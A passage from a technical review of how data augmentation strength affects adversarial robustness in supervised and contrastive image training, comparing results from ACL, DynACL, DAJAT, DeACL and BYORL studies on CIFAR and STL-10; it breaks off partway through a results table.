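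*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* also tests RandAugment's transformations one at a time, in an appendix that compares each one's robust accuracy with the median for all of them at two strengths. Inverting the colours gave a result 6.8 points below the median at the lower strength and 5.2 below at the higher. Posterising, which reduces the number of distinct colour values, was 0.6 and 4.2 points below. Changes in colour saturation, contrast and brightness were all slightly above the median. Removing inversion, posterising and a third harmful transformation from the pool raised RandAugment's score from 55.46% to 56.51%. Combining this reduced pool with CutMix gave 58.09%.

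Moderate changes in saturation, contrast and brightness, which resemble the colour jitter in contrastive learning, did no visible harm in these results. This makes it less clear that colour changes are the problem. In Addepalli and colleagues' set-up, however, adding colour jitter to the mild recipe modestly lowered a ResNet-18's robust accuracy, from 50.00% to 48.82%.

A varied pool can also be useful when some of its transformations are harmful on their own. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, studied a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 50 times as many images as its smallest, using a loss that corrects for this imbalance. Of the transformations in RandAugment's pool, only contrast improved robust accuracy by itself, and three of the others lowered it a lot. Yet adding those three to a pool of the other eleven raised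 robust accuracy from 32.12% to 34.24%. The same network without RandAugment scored 31.78%.

Yue and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater diversity of the training images. They compared the networks at their best epochs, so the gain doesn't come only from preventing overfitting late in training. Unequal class sizes also leave more room for improvement, since the smallest class has only about a hundred images. RandAugment still added 1.4 points when they made the classes more equal, with the largest ten times the size of the smallest.

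### Hardness, diversity and network size

Stronger augmentation usually makes training images both harder and more varied. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, tried to separate these effects. They defined the hardness of an augmentation by how much it helps an attacker:

$$\mathrm{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on plain test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on augmented test images}}$$

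Hardness is the ratio of a reference network's accuracy under attack on plain images to its accuracy under attack on augmented ones. The reference network is adversarially trained without augmentation. The paper's network correctly classified 46.93% of plain test images under PGD attack. Rotating the images by 3 degrees lowered this to about 45%, a hardness of 1.04, and rotating them by 31 degrees lowered it to about 15%, a hardness of 3.12.

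To study hardness, they trained a small network, WRN-34-1, with one transformation at a time and kept its variety low. Cutout, for example, always removed the same part of the image. As hardness increased, they saw roughly three stages:

1. Standard and robust accuracy both rise. Only some transformations showed this, and only at low hardness.
2. Standard accuracy falls, but robust accuracy keeps rising because the network overfits less.
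3. Both fall, because the network can no longer fit the training images well. This stage appeared when they stacked several augmentations.

Robust overfitting kept shrinking through all three stages, so less overfitting doesn't prove that an augmentation is helping. The measure also has exceptions. When Li and Spratling removed nearly all colour from the images, robust accuracy fell to the level of training without augmentation, although milder colour changes had helped. They suggest that removing so much colour made the training images less varied.

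They then increased variety while keeping average hardness fixed. Drawing from up to ten kinds of transformation instead of one, or using cutout to remove a different part of each image, raised both standard and robust accuracy. Varying the strength from image to image improved standard accuracy for almost every transformation, but robust accuracy for only a few.

The augmentation hardness a network can tolerate depends on its size. Li and Spratling compared several recipes on the small network and the larger ResNet-18, without weight averaging. The table gives robust accuracy at the best epoch.

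| Augmentation | WRN-34-1 (%) | ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip and pad-and-crop | 45.11 | 48.21 |
| Cutout | 45.22 | 49.18 |
| CutMix | 45.10 | 49.73 |
| AutoAugment | 42.62 | 49.15 |
| Li and Spratling's recipe | 46.15 | 50.74 |

With AutoAugment, the small network lost 2.5 points and the larger one gained 0.9. The best cutout patch was 8 by 8 pixels for the small network and 20 by 20 for the larger one. Li and Spratling's own recipe combines flips, varied crops, colour or shape changes, and random erasing, and they tune its hardness for each network. A ResNet-18 trained with it still had 49.99% robust accuracy at the end of training, while one trained with the mild recipe had fallen to 42.46%. Augmentation alone therefore beat early stopping, which Rice and colleagues had not achieved with cutout or mixup.

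Rebuffi and colleagues saw a related pattern with CutMix. It raised robust accuracy on every network they tried, but standard accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the ResNet-18 and rose by one to two points on the Wide ResNets. When they added 500,000 extra images, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% on the WRN-28-10 but raised it from 65.88% to 66.56% on the WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters. They suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity to use both the extra images and the augmented ones.

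### Separate normalisation for mild and strong augmentation

Addepalli and colleagues designed DAJAT to get the variety of strong augmentation without losing the match to plain test images. It trains on several versions of each image at once. One version gets only a flip and pad-and-crop, and up to three others also get AutoAugment. DAJAT attacks each version separately and passes them all through the same convolutional weights. The mild and strong versions have separate batch normalisation layers, much as ACL has separate layers for clean and attacked views. The loss also penalises disagreement between the network's predictions for different versions of an image. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for mild augmentation.

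They compared these recipes on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and the GAMA attack.

| Training images | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild only | 82.41 | 50.00 |
| AutoAugment only | 82.54 | 48.11 |
| One mild and three AutoAugment versions, shared normalisation | 86.68 | 43.57 |
| One mild and three AutoAugment versions, separate normalisation (DAJAT) | 86.67 | 51.81 |

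The last two rows use the same kinds of image and the same loss, but separate normalisation gives 8.2 points more robust accuracy than shared normalisation. Shared normalisation did not reduce standard accuracy, so tests on clean images alone would have missed the problem. The learned scale and shift of the two sets of normalisation layers differed most near the network's input, which fits the view that strong augmentation mainly disturbs low-level image statistics.

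DAJAT reached 51.27% robust accuracy with one mild and one AutoAugment version of each image, compared with 49.88% with two mild versions and 49.71% with two AutoAugment versions. Its gain therefore doesn't come merely from seeing more versions of each image. Colour jitter had lowered robust accuracy when added to ordinary training, but DAJAT reached 51.62% when it used colour jitter in place of AutoAugment, with two strong versions of each image. ProFeAT, the label-free method, also combines weak and strong views.

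The size of the robustness gain depends on the baseline. DAJAT with two strong versions scored 51.48% under AutoAttack after 110 epochs. A strong supervised baseline with mild augmentation and averaged weights scored 51.45% after 200 epochs, with each epoch taking about as long as one of DAJAT's. DAJAT's advantage was clearer in standard accuracy, at 85.99% against 81.99%. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, DAJAT's robust accuracy was 27.69% against 25.97% when both methods trained for 200 epochs.

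### Why do the studies disagree?

Four of the studies compared AutoAugment with milder augmentation, and their results differ on whether it helps. The table gives the change in robust accuracy when AutoAugment is added, using each network's best epoch where the study reports one.

| Study | Network | Epochs | Averaged weights | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Spratling | WRN-34-1 | 200 | No | −2.5 |
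| Li and Spratling | ResNet-18 | 200 | No | +0.9 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 110 | Yes | −1.9 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 110 | Yes | −1.6 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 400 | Yes | +1.2 |
| Yue and colleagues, unequal classes | ResNet-18 | 100 | No | +1.9 |
| Yue and colleagues, unequal classes | WRN-34-10 | 100 | No | +4.4 |

Network size is the simplest explanation for the first two rows, since Li and Spratling trained both networks in the same way. It can't explain why AutoAugment helped their ResNet-18 but hurt the ResNet-18 trained by Addepalli and colleagues. One likely reason is that Addepalli and colleagues' training procedure had already almost eliminated robust overfitting, so there was less of it for augmentation to reduce. The recipes also differed, because Li and Spratling's version of AutoAugment included cutout. Li and Spratling think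 earlier studies conflict partly because they used the name AutoAugment inconsistently.

Weight averaging helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient, since Li and Spratling improved robustness without it and Addepalli and colleagues lost robustness with it. Rebuffi and colleagues also averaged weights but trained for almost four times as long as Addepalli and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference between their results. CutMix lowered a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 50.00% to 41.57% in the 110-epoch experiments but raised it from 50.52% to 52.28% in the 400-epoch ones. Changes borrowed from other work, including a different activation function, recovered about six of the lost percentage points in the shorter experiments. No one varied training length alone, so its effect remains uncertain.

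Some of the disagreement comes from testing with weak attacks. An earlier study reported that AutoAugment greatly improves robustness, but it measured robustness with PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Li and Spratling repeated the experiment and found the same improvement under PGD. Under AutoAttack, however, the ResNet-18 finished training at 48.71% accuracy, only half a percentage point above the best epoch of the mild recipe.

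Researchers are still looking for a general account of which augmentations help. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, prove that augmentations help a network generalise if they produce many images close to the original. Such images lead training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Their theory covers several kinds of robustness and is not specific to adversarial training. It is consistent with the harm from colour inversion, but it doesn't obviously explain why cutout and CutMix worked best with large windows. *The Power of Many* (2025) combines diverse augmentations to improve adversarial robustness.

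Strong augmentation is therefore most likely to do harm when the network is small, when the augmentation destroys low-level features, or when mild and strong images share normalisation layers. Varied augmentation can improve robustness if its hardness suits the network, and it can help more when data are scarce or overfitting is severe. But none of the successful recipes enlarges crops as small as a tenth of the image, as contrastive learning does at $s = 1$. For the contrastive recipe, the most direct supervised evidence is still the strength test by Luo and colleagues, in which aggressive augmentation did harm.

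## What happens to robustness as augmentation gets stronger, and why?

Luo and colleagues report that in ordinary training on CIFAR-10, contrastive learning without labels is almost as accurate as supervised learning (92.58% versus 93.02%). Under adversarial training the gap is much larger, and ACL's robust accuracy is 8.6 points below that of supervised learning. They attribute much of this gap to ACL's strong augmentation.

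Weakening the augmentation makes ACL more robust, up to a point, but lowers standard accuracy. There are three main explanations for why strong augmentation hurts robustness. Augmented training images may differ too much from test images, views of different classes may become nearly identical, or the training task may be too hard. Experiments that change the training procedure give some support to the explanations based on image differences and difficulty, but don't cleanly separate the two. The evidence that nearly identical views reduce robustness is only correlational.

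### Training at a fixed strength

Luo and colleagues used ACL to pretrain ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with different augmentation strengths $s$ between 0 and 1, keeping $s$ constant throughout each run. They tested each encoder with linear probing.

| Pretraining | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ACL, s = 1 | 37.62 |
| ACL, s = 0.5 | 41.79 |
| Supervised adversarial training, mild augmentation | 46.23 |

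Halving the strength added 4.2 points, which closes just under half of the gap to supervised training. This gain is probably much larger than chance variation between runs. *ProFeAT* reports a standard deviation in robust accuracy below 0.2 points for two other label-free methods, each run three times on CIFAR-10.

Augmentation much weaker than this was harmful again. Luo and colleagues conclude that no fixed strength can close the gap, so they lowered the strength during training instead.

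As augmentation became stronger, the encoder recognised unperturbed test images more accurately, but those images also became easier to attack. $s = 0.5$ was chosen as a reasonable compromise between standard accuracy and robustness. A good explanation has to cover both effects.

The training curves rule out robust overfitting as the cause. ACL's accuracy under PGD attack kept rising throughout pretraining with full-strength augmentation, while that of supervised adversarial training fell substantially in the later epochs. ACL's problem is that its robustness improves too slowly or levels off too low. Because ACL has little overfitting to prevent, it also lacks one of the main benefits that strong augmentation has in supervised training.

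ACL and supervised adversarial training differ in weight decay as well as augmentation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. ACL sets it to 0.000001, while supervised adversarial training typically uses 0.0005. The paper's own method, DeACL, trains a robust network to imitate an ordinary contrastive encoder. Lowering DeACL's weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000001 reduced robust accuracy from 45.31% to 34.77% and raised standard accuracy from 80.17% to 81.88%.

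That drop is larger than the gap between ACL and supervised training. Weight decay may matter less in ACL, since DeACL is a different method, but it could well account for some of the 8.6 points. The comparison between $s = 1$ and $s = 0.5$ doesn't have this problem if the other settings stayed the same, though the best strength might be different with heavier weight decay.

### Is cropping or colour to blame?

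Luo and colleagues varied cropping and colour together, whereas Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) varied only colour in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*. Their method, BYORL, is self-supervised adversarial training without negative examples. One network receives an attacked view of an image and learns to predict the output of a second network, which receives a clean view of the same image. The second network's weights are a slowly changing average of the first's.

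BYORL was trained on CIFAR-10 with colour strengths from 0 to 1 and tested with a set of attacks similar to AutoAttack. Its standard and robust accuracy were both fairly stable between 0.1 and 0.5. The best setting, 0.3, improved robust accuracy by only 0.34 points over the usual setting of 0.5. If BYORL's scale is the same as SimCLR's, 0.5 gives the colour jitter that ACL uses at $s = 1$, so reducing that jitter to a fifth of its strength made little difference.

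This suggests that cropping causes most of the harm in ACL, because halving cropping and colour together gained 4.2 points. But the comparison is indirect. BYORL has no negatives and attacks only one view in each pair, and Gowal and colleagues used a larger network and a stronger training attack. Neither team varied the crop size alone.

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* compares two kinds of cropping using EMP-SSL, a label-free method that takes many pieces of each image instead of two views. Under adversarial training, crops of varying sizes gave more robustness, while patches of one fixed size gave higher standard accuracy. A wide range of crop sizes therefore isn't always bad for robustness. One possible reason is that some of the varied crops show most of the picture, as test images do.

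Another experiment seems at first to contradict Luo and colleagues. In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared pretraining with and without SimCLR's cropping and colour distortion. They pretrained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on clean images and 1,200 on attacked ones, then trained a new final layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with robustness measured by PGD.

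| Pretraining | Crop and colour augmentation | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial contrastive, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 83.1 | 39.3 |
| Adversarial contrastive, CIFAR-10 | No | 82.2 | 38.9 |
| Adversarial contrastive, CIFAR-100 | Yes | 74.9 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial contrastive, CIFAR-100 | No | 74.1 | 16.7 |
| Clean contrastive, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 89.7 | 0.4 |
| Clean contrastive, CIFAR-10 | No | 88.9 | 0.1 |

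Removing the augmentations lowered robust accuracy slightly. This doesn't rule out a peak at medium strength, because the experiment compares only the two extremes. Luo and colleagues also found that very weak augmentation is harmful.

The last row gives reason to doubt that this experiment tests pretraining at all. Clean contrastive learning supposedly reached 88.9% without cropping or colour distortion, whereas nearly uncropped views gave only 25% in the cropping experiment behind the augmentation-overlap theory. Xing and colleagues don't say at which stage they removed the augmentations. If they did so only while training the final layer, differences of about a point would be unsurprising. Luo and colleagues' experiment is therefore much better evidence about augmentation strength.

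### The gap between training and test images

An encoder trained at $s = 1$ learns to resist attacks on enlarged, recoloured crops of photographs, but researchers test it on whole photographs in their original colours. Luo and colleagues argue that its robustness transfers poorly to these whole photographs. They call the difference between the training and test images the distribution gap and measure it with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard way of comparing two datasets.

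MMD starts from a kernel $k$, a function that is 1 for two identical images and approaches 0 as they become more different. If $x$ and $x'$ are random augmented training images, and $y$ and $y'$ are random plain test images, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The first two terms give the average similarity within each collection, and the last gives the similarity between the two collections. If both collections follow the same distribution, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. If the training images are mostly zoomed-in fragments, their similarity to each other differs from their similarity to the test images, and the MMD is positive.

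Luo and colleagues computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) by turning each image into a list of its 3,072 colour values and comparing the lists using a Gaussian kernel with four widths. The contrastive augmentations gave an MMD six times that of the supervised ones, which only flip and slightly shift the images. Adversarial perturbations alone hardly changed the distribution. The MMD shrank steadily as the researchers lowered the augmentation strength $s$.

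Raw colour values are a crude basis for comparing images, since moving an object by a few pixels can change many of them. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a perceptual similarity score, which compares the features a trained network computes from each image, and found the same trend.

These measurements show that strong augmentation creates a larger gap, but not how much the gap reduces robustness. The factor of six depends on the kernel and has no fixed relation to accuracy. The gap is also smallest at $s = 0$, where ACL does badly, so at best it can explain why robustness falls above medium strength. The poor results at very low strength must have another cause, such as the lack of overlap between views.

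The link with robustness is also only a correlation, because raising $s$ changes both the gap and the difficulty of training. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* gives another reason for caution about such measurements. It tested five augmentation methods at increasing probabilities and described the augmented images with several metrics, which gave contradictory evidence. Newer methods designed to improve robustness did so only when combined with classical augmentations such as flipping and rotation, and reduced it when used alone.

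The best interventional evidence for the distribution gap comes from supervised training. Addepalli and colleagues' DAJAT gained 8.2 points of robust accuracy just by using separate normalisation layers for mildly and strongly augmented images. This shows that a mismatch in image statistics can greatly reduce robustness, but we can't infer how much of ACL's loss comes from such a mismatch, because ACL augments all its training images strongly and has no mild images to fit separate layers to.

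### Does theory show that a larger gap does harm?

Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, using a different measure of the gap called the Wasserstein distance. Suppose that changing an image $x$ into an image $x'$ has a cost $c(x, x')$. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution of images into another:

$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{M \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim M}[c(x,x')]$$

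Here $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all ways to pair images from $P$ with images from $Q$. If the augmentations barely alter the images, each plain image can be paired with a similar augmented one, so the distance is small.

The argument also needs a version of the loss that allows for an attacker. Let $\ell(\theta; x)$ be the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on image $x$. The attacker may change a training image $x_0$ by any amount but pays a penalty $\gamma$ for each unit of cost:

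$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; x_0) = \sup_x \big\{ \ell(\theta; x) - \gamma\, c(x, x_0) \big\}$$

A high $\gamma$ discourages large changes, so $\phi_\gamma$ stays close to the ordinary loss. A low $\gamma$ allows stronger attacks. If the distance between the test distribution and the augmented training distribution is at most $\rho$, the following holds with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-t}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\mathrm{test}}}[\ell(\theta; x)] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}_{\mathrm{aug}}}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; x)] + \epsilon_n(t)$$

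The second term on the right is the average attacked loss on the $n$ augmented training images. The third accounts for the training set being a finite sample and shrinks as $n$ grows. Stronger augmentation increases $\rho$ and therefore the first term. Luo and colleagues conclude that a very large gap guarantees poor test performance.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the inequality, which only gives an upper bound on the test loss. If the bound is 1 for one recipe and 2 for another, the actual loss could be 0.5 with both, or lower with the second. The proof also assumes that the loss never exceeds some maximum. Once the bound passes that maximum, increasing $\rho$ further doesn't weaken the guarantee.

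The theorem has a more serious mismatch with the experiment. Its left-hand side is the loss on unperturbed test images, so the theorem is about standard performance, although the training loss on the right-hand side includes an attacker. If a looser bound meant a worse network, standard accuracy would fall as augmentation got stronger, but it rose in the fixed-strength experiment.

It is possible to extend the bound to attacked test images. Suppose $c$ is a distance, and the attacker can move each test image by at most $\varepsilon$ as measured by $c$. By the triangle inequality, the attacked test images then lie within $\rho + \varepsilon$ of the augmented training images, so the bound becomes

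$$\gamma(\rho + \varepsilon) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}_{\mathrm{aug}}}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; x)] + \epsilon_n(t)$$

The bounds for clean and attacked images now differ only by the constant $\gamma\varepsilon$. For a given $\gamma$, a larger gap loosens both by the same amount, so it can't explain why one kind of accuracy improves while the other gets worse.

The theorem also treats the loss as a function of one image. The contrastive loss depends on two views and all their negatives, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to ACL's pretraining. The distribution gap may still cause low robustness, but this explanation must also assume that robustness transfers between different kinds of images less well than recognition does, as Addepalli and colleagues' argument about pixel values suggests. For example, an enlarged wheel may help an encoder recognise a whole car, but the perturbations that cause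 errors on the two images can be quite different.

### Views of different classes that become nearly identical

Strong augmentation can also produce views that no network could classify robustly. Many photographs contain a patch of pure black or white. If a cat and a bird are each photographed against a black background, close crops of the two photographs may both be entirely black.

An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 steps can make two views identical if no colour value differs by more than 16 steps between them. For example, if one view is entirely black, with every value at 0, and another is a uniform dark grey, with every value at 12, the attacker can change every value in both to 6. A model can therefore classify the training data robustly only if every pair of images from different classes is more than 16/255 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

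An earlier study that Luo and colleagues cite found that CIFAR-10 meets this requirement with the mild augmentations used in supervised training. Luo and colleagues tested the contrastive recipe by augmenting every training image 50 times, and found that the smallest distance between views of images from different classes was close to zero. Weaker augmentation removed the problem, as expected, because every crop at $s = 0.5$ covers more than half of the image and few photographs have a uniform area that large.

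Luo and colleagues argue that such views give the network contradictory training examples, which blur the boundary between classes. But a minimum distance of zero only shows that at least one pair of views from different classes matches. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 50 augmentations of each give 2.5 million views and about 2.8 trillion pairs from different classes. The minimum would be zero whether one of those pairs matched or a tenth of them did, but only the second case would be likely to do serious damage.

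Drawing more views of each photograph can only lower the minimum. A thousand epochs with two views per epoch give 2,000 views of each photograph, so pretraining will include even closer pairs than Luo and colleagues found. This doesn't show how often such pairs occur during pretraining.

Some indirect evidence suggests that such pairs are uncommon. In the cropping experiment behind the augmentation-overlap theory, the setting closest to $s = 1$ produced a graph in which only 3.6% of the connections joined different classes. But that experiment compared the learned features of unperturbed views, so it doesn't show how many pairs are within 16/255 of each other.

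Clean contrastive learning also produces identical black crops. No encoder can tell them apart, with or without an attacker, yet strong augmentation raises standard accuracy. For inseparability to explain ACL's lost robustness, many pairs would have to be distinct enough for clean training but close enough for an attacker to merge. One test could count the views that have a neighbour of another class within 16/255. Another could pretrain ACL at $s = 1$ while discarding nearly uniform crops. If this hardly changed robustness, inseparability in this form would be a minor factor. Luo and colleagues ran neither test, so their evidence remains a correlation between the minimum distance and robustness as $s$ changes.

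### Is the training task too hard?

A third explanation is that strong augmentation and attacks together make the task too difficult. ACL asks the encoder to give similar representations to two views of a photograph after an attacker has pushed both of them apart. Suppose one view shows a whole car and the other an enlarged wheel in greyscale. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the views, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ their perturbations and $f$ the encoder, the triangle inequality gives

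$$\|f(v_1+\delta_1) - f(v_2+\delta_2)\| \le \|f(v_1)-f(v_2)\| + \|f(v_1+\delta_1)-f(v_1)\| + \|f(v_2+\delta_2)-f(v_2)\|$$

The first term on the right measures how much augmentation separates the clean views. The other two measure how far the attacker can move each view. An encoder has to make all three small to guarantee that the attacked views match. With mild augmentation, the first term is small from the start, so training can focus on reducing the other two. With strong augmentation, much of the encoder's capacity may go into matching the car with its wheel.

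Several groups have proposed versions of this idea. Zhang and colleagues designed DeACL because they thought learning representations and robustness together made optimisation unnecessarily complicated. *ProFeAT* lists both the distribution gap and the added complexity of training as reasons strong augmentation can do harm. Gowal and colleagues saw BYORL struggle on CIFAR-100 with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and suggested that a network of a given size needs an easier matching task when the attacks are harder to resist. Their evidence was the small gain of 0.34 points from weaker colour distortion.

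**Network size.** If the task exceeds the network's capacity, a larger network should help. Gowal and colleagues doubled the width of BYORL's ResNet-34, which raised robust accuracy from 41.30% to 43.24%, but doubling it again gave 43.19%. *ProFeAT* tested a version of Luo and colleagues' method with decreasing augmentation strength on CIFAR-10. It scored 45.50% on a WRN-34-10, below the 46.46% reported for the much smaller ResNet-18. Capacity alone therefore doesn't seem to be the limit for these methods, though neither test varied augmentation strength and network size together. In supervised training, Li and Spratling found that larger networks tolerate harder augmentation, and the same could be true of ACL.

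Adversarial training only works if the attack finds damaging perturbations, which can be harder without labels. Gowal and colleagues varied the strength of the training attack by training BYORL with different numbers of PGD steps.

| PGD steps during training | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 81.4 | 37.9 |
| 20 | 80.3 | 42.6 |
| 40 | 79.6 | 43.4 |

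With five steps, the network learned to defeat the weak training attack without becoming robust to stronger ones. ACL also uses five steps and doesn't fail in this way, so the numbers don't apply directly to ACL. But in the table, as in the fixed-strength experiment, standard accuracy rises while robust accuracy falls. Strong augmentation could have a similar effect to a weaker attack if most of the loss comes from the distance between the two clean views and the perturbations add comparatively little. This would explain both trends, but it is only a conjecture, because Luo and colleagues didn't measure how much the training attack raises the loss at each augmentation strength.

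In a simulation from the theoretical analysis by Xing and colleagues, the attacker did its damage almost entirely by making different images look alike. This casts doubt on the idea that matching attacked positives is the main problem. The simulation used a two-layer network whose hidden units each respond to one or more features of an image, and increased the number of features per unit from one to ten. For negative pairs, the loss under attack rose from 0.83 to 0.99, while the clean loss stayed at about 0.74. For positive pairs, the loss stayed below 0.001 with or without an attack.

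In their model, however, the two images in a positive pair contain the same features and differ only by random noise, and the attacker changes just one of them. Images of a car and its wheel differ much more than that, so the analysis doesn't cover the case where the task should be hardest.

**The contrastive loss.** DeACL lets researchers change parts of the task separately. In its second stage, which uses no negatives, a robust student network learns to match the teacher's representation of each clean image and to keep its own representation of the attacked image close to that of the clean one. When Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive term to this stage, robust accuracy fell by 11 points, to 34.18%, and standard accuracy fell by eight, to 72.19%. The contrastive loss can therefore make robust training harder even when a teacher already supplies good representations. Standard accuracy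 fell too, so this pattern differs from the one strong augmentation produces in ACL.

They also varied the augmentation of the student's clean and attacked images independently. Weak augmentation is the usual supervised recipe. Strong augmentation goes beyond $s = 1$ because it includes blur and solarisation (which inverts the brighter colours) as well as SimCLR's crops and colour changes.

| Clean images | Attacked images | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
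|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 80.17 | 45.31 |
| Strong | Weak | 74.85 | 34.47 |
| Weak | Strong | 79.93 | 7.62 |
| Strong | Strong | 48.12 | 6.93 |

Strongly augmenting only the attacked images removed almost all the robustness and left standard accuracy unchanged. The contrastive loss can't be the cause, since this stage has no negatives. Zhang and colleagues report a similar effect in AdvCL, a 2021 contrastive method that augments clean images strongly and attacked images weakly. It performed much worse when the attacked images were strongly augmented too.

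This is the clearest intervention in label-free training, and it shows that most of the harm comes from the images that the attacker perturbs. The result fits the distribution-gap explanation, because the student learns to recognise mildly augmented images and to resist attacks on heavily augmented ones, and only the recognition carries over at test time. But it also fits the difficulty explanation. When only the attacked images are strongly augmented, the student must match each one to a mildly augmented clean image, so it must overcome the augmentation and the attack at once.

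Testing the networks on strongly augmented images under attack could help separate the two explanations. If the distribution gap is the only problem, a network should be robust on augmented images like those it trained on and fail mainly on plain ones. If the training task was too hard, it should do badly on both. Luo et al. and Zhang et al. report robustness only on plain images. In supervised training, Addepalli et al.'s ResNet-18 with AutoAugment was almost five points less robust on augmented test images than on plain ones. This favours the explanation that the task was too hard, although augmented images may also be harder for any network to classify.

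## How does annealing the augmentation work, and how much does it gain?

Because no fixed augmentation strength gave ACL both good representations and good robustness, Luo and colleagues reduced the strength during training. Their method, DynACL (dynamic adversarial contrastive learning), starts with the full augmentations used in contrastive learning, so that the encoder can learn which images belong together. It ends with almost unaltered images, like those in the test set.

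On CIFAR-10, DynACL reached 45.04% robust accuracy under linear probing, compared with 37.62% for ACL. Part of that gain comes from other changes to the training procedure, and most of the gain disappears after adversarial full fine-tuning on the same dataset.

### The schedule

DynACL divides pretraining into equal stages and lowers the augmentation strength $s$ at the start of each new stage. With $T$ epochs in total and $K$ epochs per stage, the strength in epoch $t$ is

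$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \cdot \frac{K}{T}, \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Luo and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and $K = 50$, which gives twenty stages, each 0.05 weaker than the one before. They describe the schedule as running from 1 to 0, but the last epoch is number 999, so the formula stops at 0.05.

The loss changes too. DynACL starts from ACL's equal weighting of clean and attacked views and gradually shifts weight towards the attacked ones:

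$$\mathcal{L}(t) = (1 - w(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} + (1 + w(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}, \qquad w(t) = \lambda\,(1 - s(t))$$

The reweighting rate $\lambda$ is a constant, 2/3 by default. The two weights always add up to 2, and they depend on $t$ only through $s$. The table shows five of the twenty stages of one run.

| Epochs | Strength s | Smallest crop, share of area | Probability of colour jitter | Weight of clean loss | Weight of adversarial loss |
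|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1 | 10% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250–299 | 0.75 | 32.5% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 500–549 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 750–799 | 0.25 | 77.5% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 950–999 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.63 |

Both streams use the same augmentation strength, so the clean loss also ends up with very mild augmentation. In the last stage, two views of a photograph usually differ by little more than a flip and the attacker's perturbations. Matching the clean views is then almost trivial, and the main remaining task is keeping the representation of a whole photograph stable under attack.

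Most other settings come from ACL, including the ResNet-18 encoder and the separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked views. Luo and colleagues also borrowed a momentum encoder and a stop-gradient from BYOL, a label-free method without negatives. The momentum encoder supplies target representations, as BYORL's second network does, and the stop-gradient treats them as fixed when training computes its update. After pretraining, Luo and colleagues keep the momentum encoder.

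### Pseudo-labels after pretraining

Contrastive pretraining teaches an encoder to tell individual photographs apart, but the test asks it to tell classes apart. Luo and colleagues suspected that robustness on the first task would not transfer perfectly to the second, so they added a short second phase. The extended method, DynACL++, works like this:

1. Compute a representation of every training image with the clean stream, which is more accurate than the adversarial stream on unperturbed images.
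2. Group these representations with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and use each image's cluster as its pseudo-label.
3. Freeze the adversarial stream and train a linear classifier on top of it for 10 epochs to predict the pseudo-labels.
4. Unfreeze the encoder and train it together with the classifier for 25 epochs, using TRADES on attacked images.

No step uses true labels. The classifier is trained first because an untrained one would cause large, uninformative updates to the encoder and could damage the features the encoder has already learned.

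AdvCL, the 2021 contrastive method, also trains on pseudo-labels from clustering, but it uses them throughout pretraining and gets them from a network trained on ImageNet. DynACL++ gets them from its own encoder.

### Results under linear probing

Luo and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. STL-10 has larger photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones. For each dataset, the table gives robust accuracy and then standard accuracy, both with linear probing. To keep the comparison fair, the AdvCL results use a network trained on the dataset itself instead of the ImageNet network.

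| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, robust (%) | CIFAR-100, robust (%) | STL-10, robust (%) | CIFAR-10, standard (%) | CIFAR-100, standard (%) | STL-10, standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 23.27 | 29.21 | 84.35 | 58.98 | 49.38 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 15.68 | 33.24 | 79.32 | 45.34 | 71.21 |
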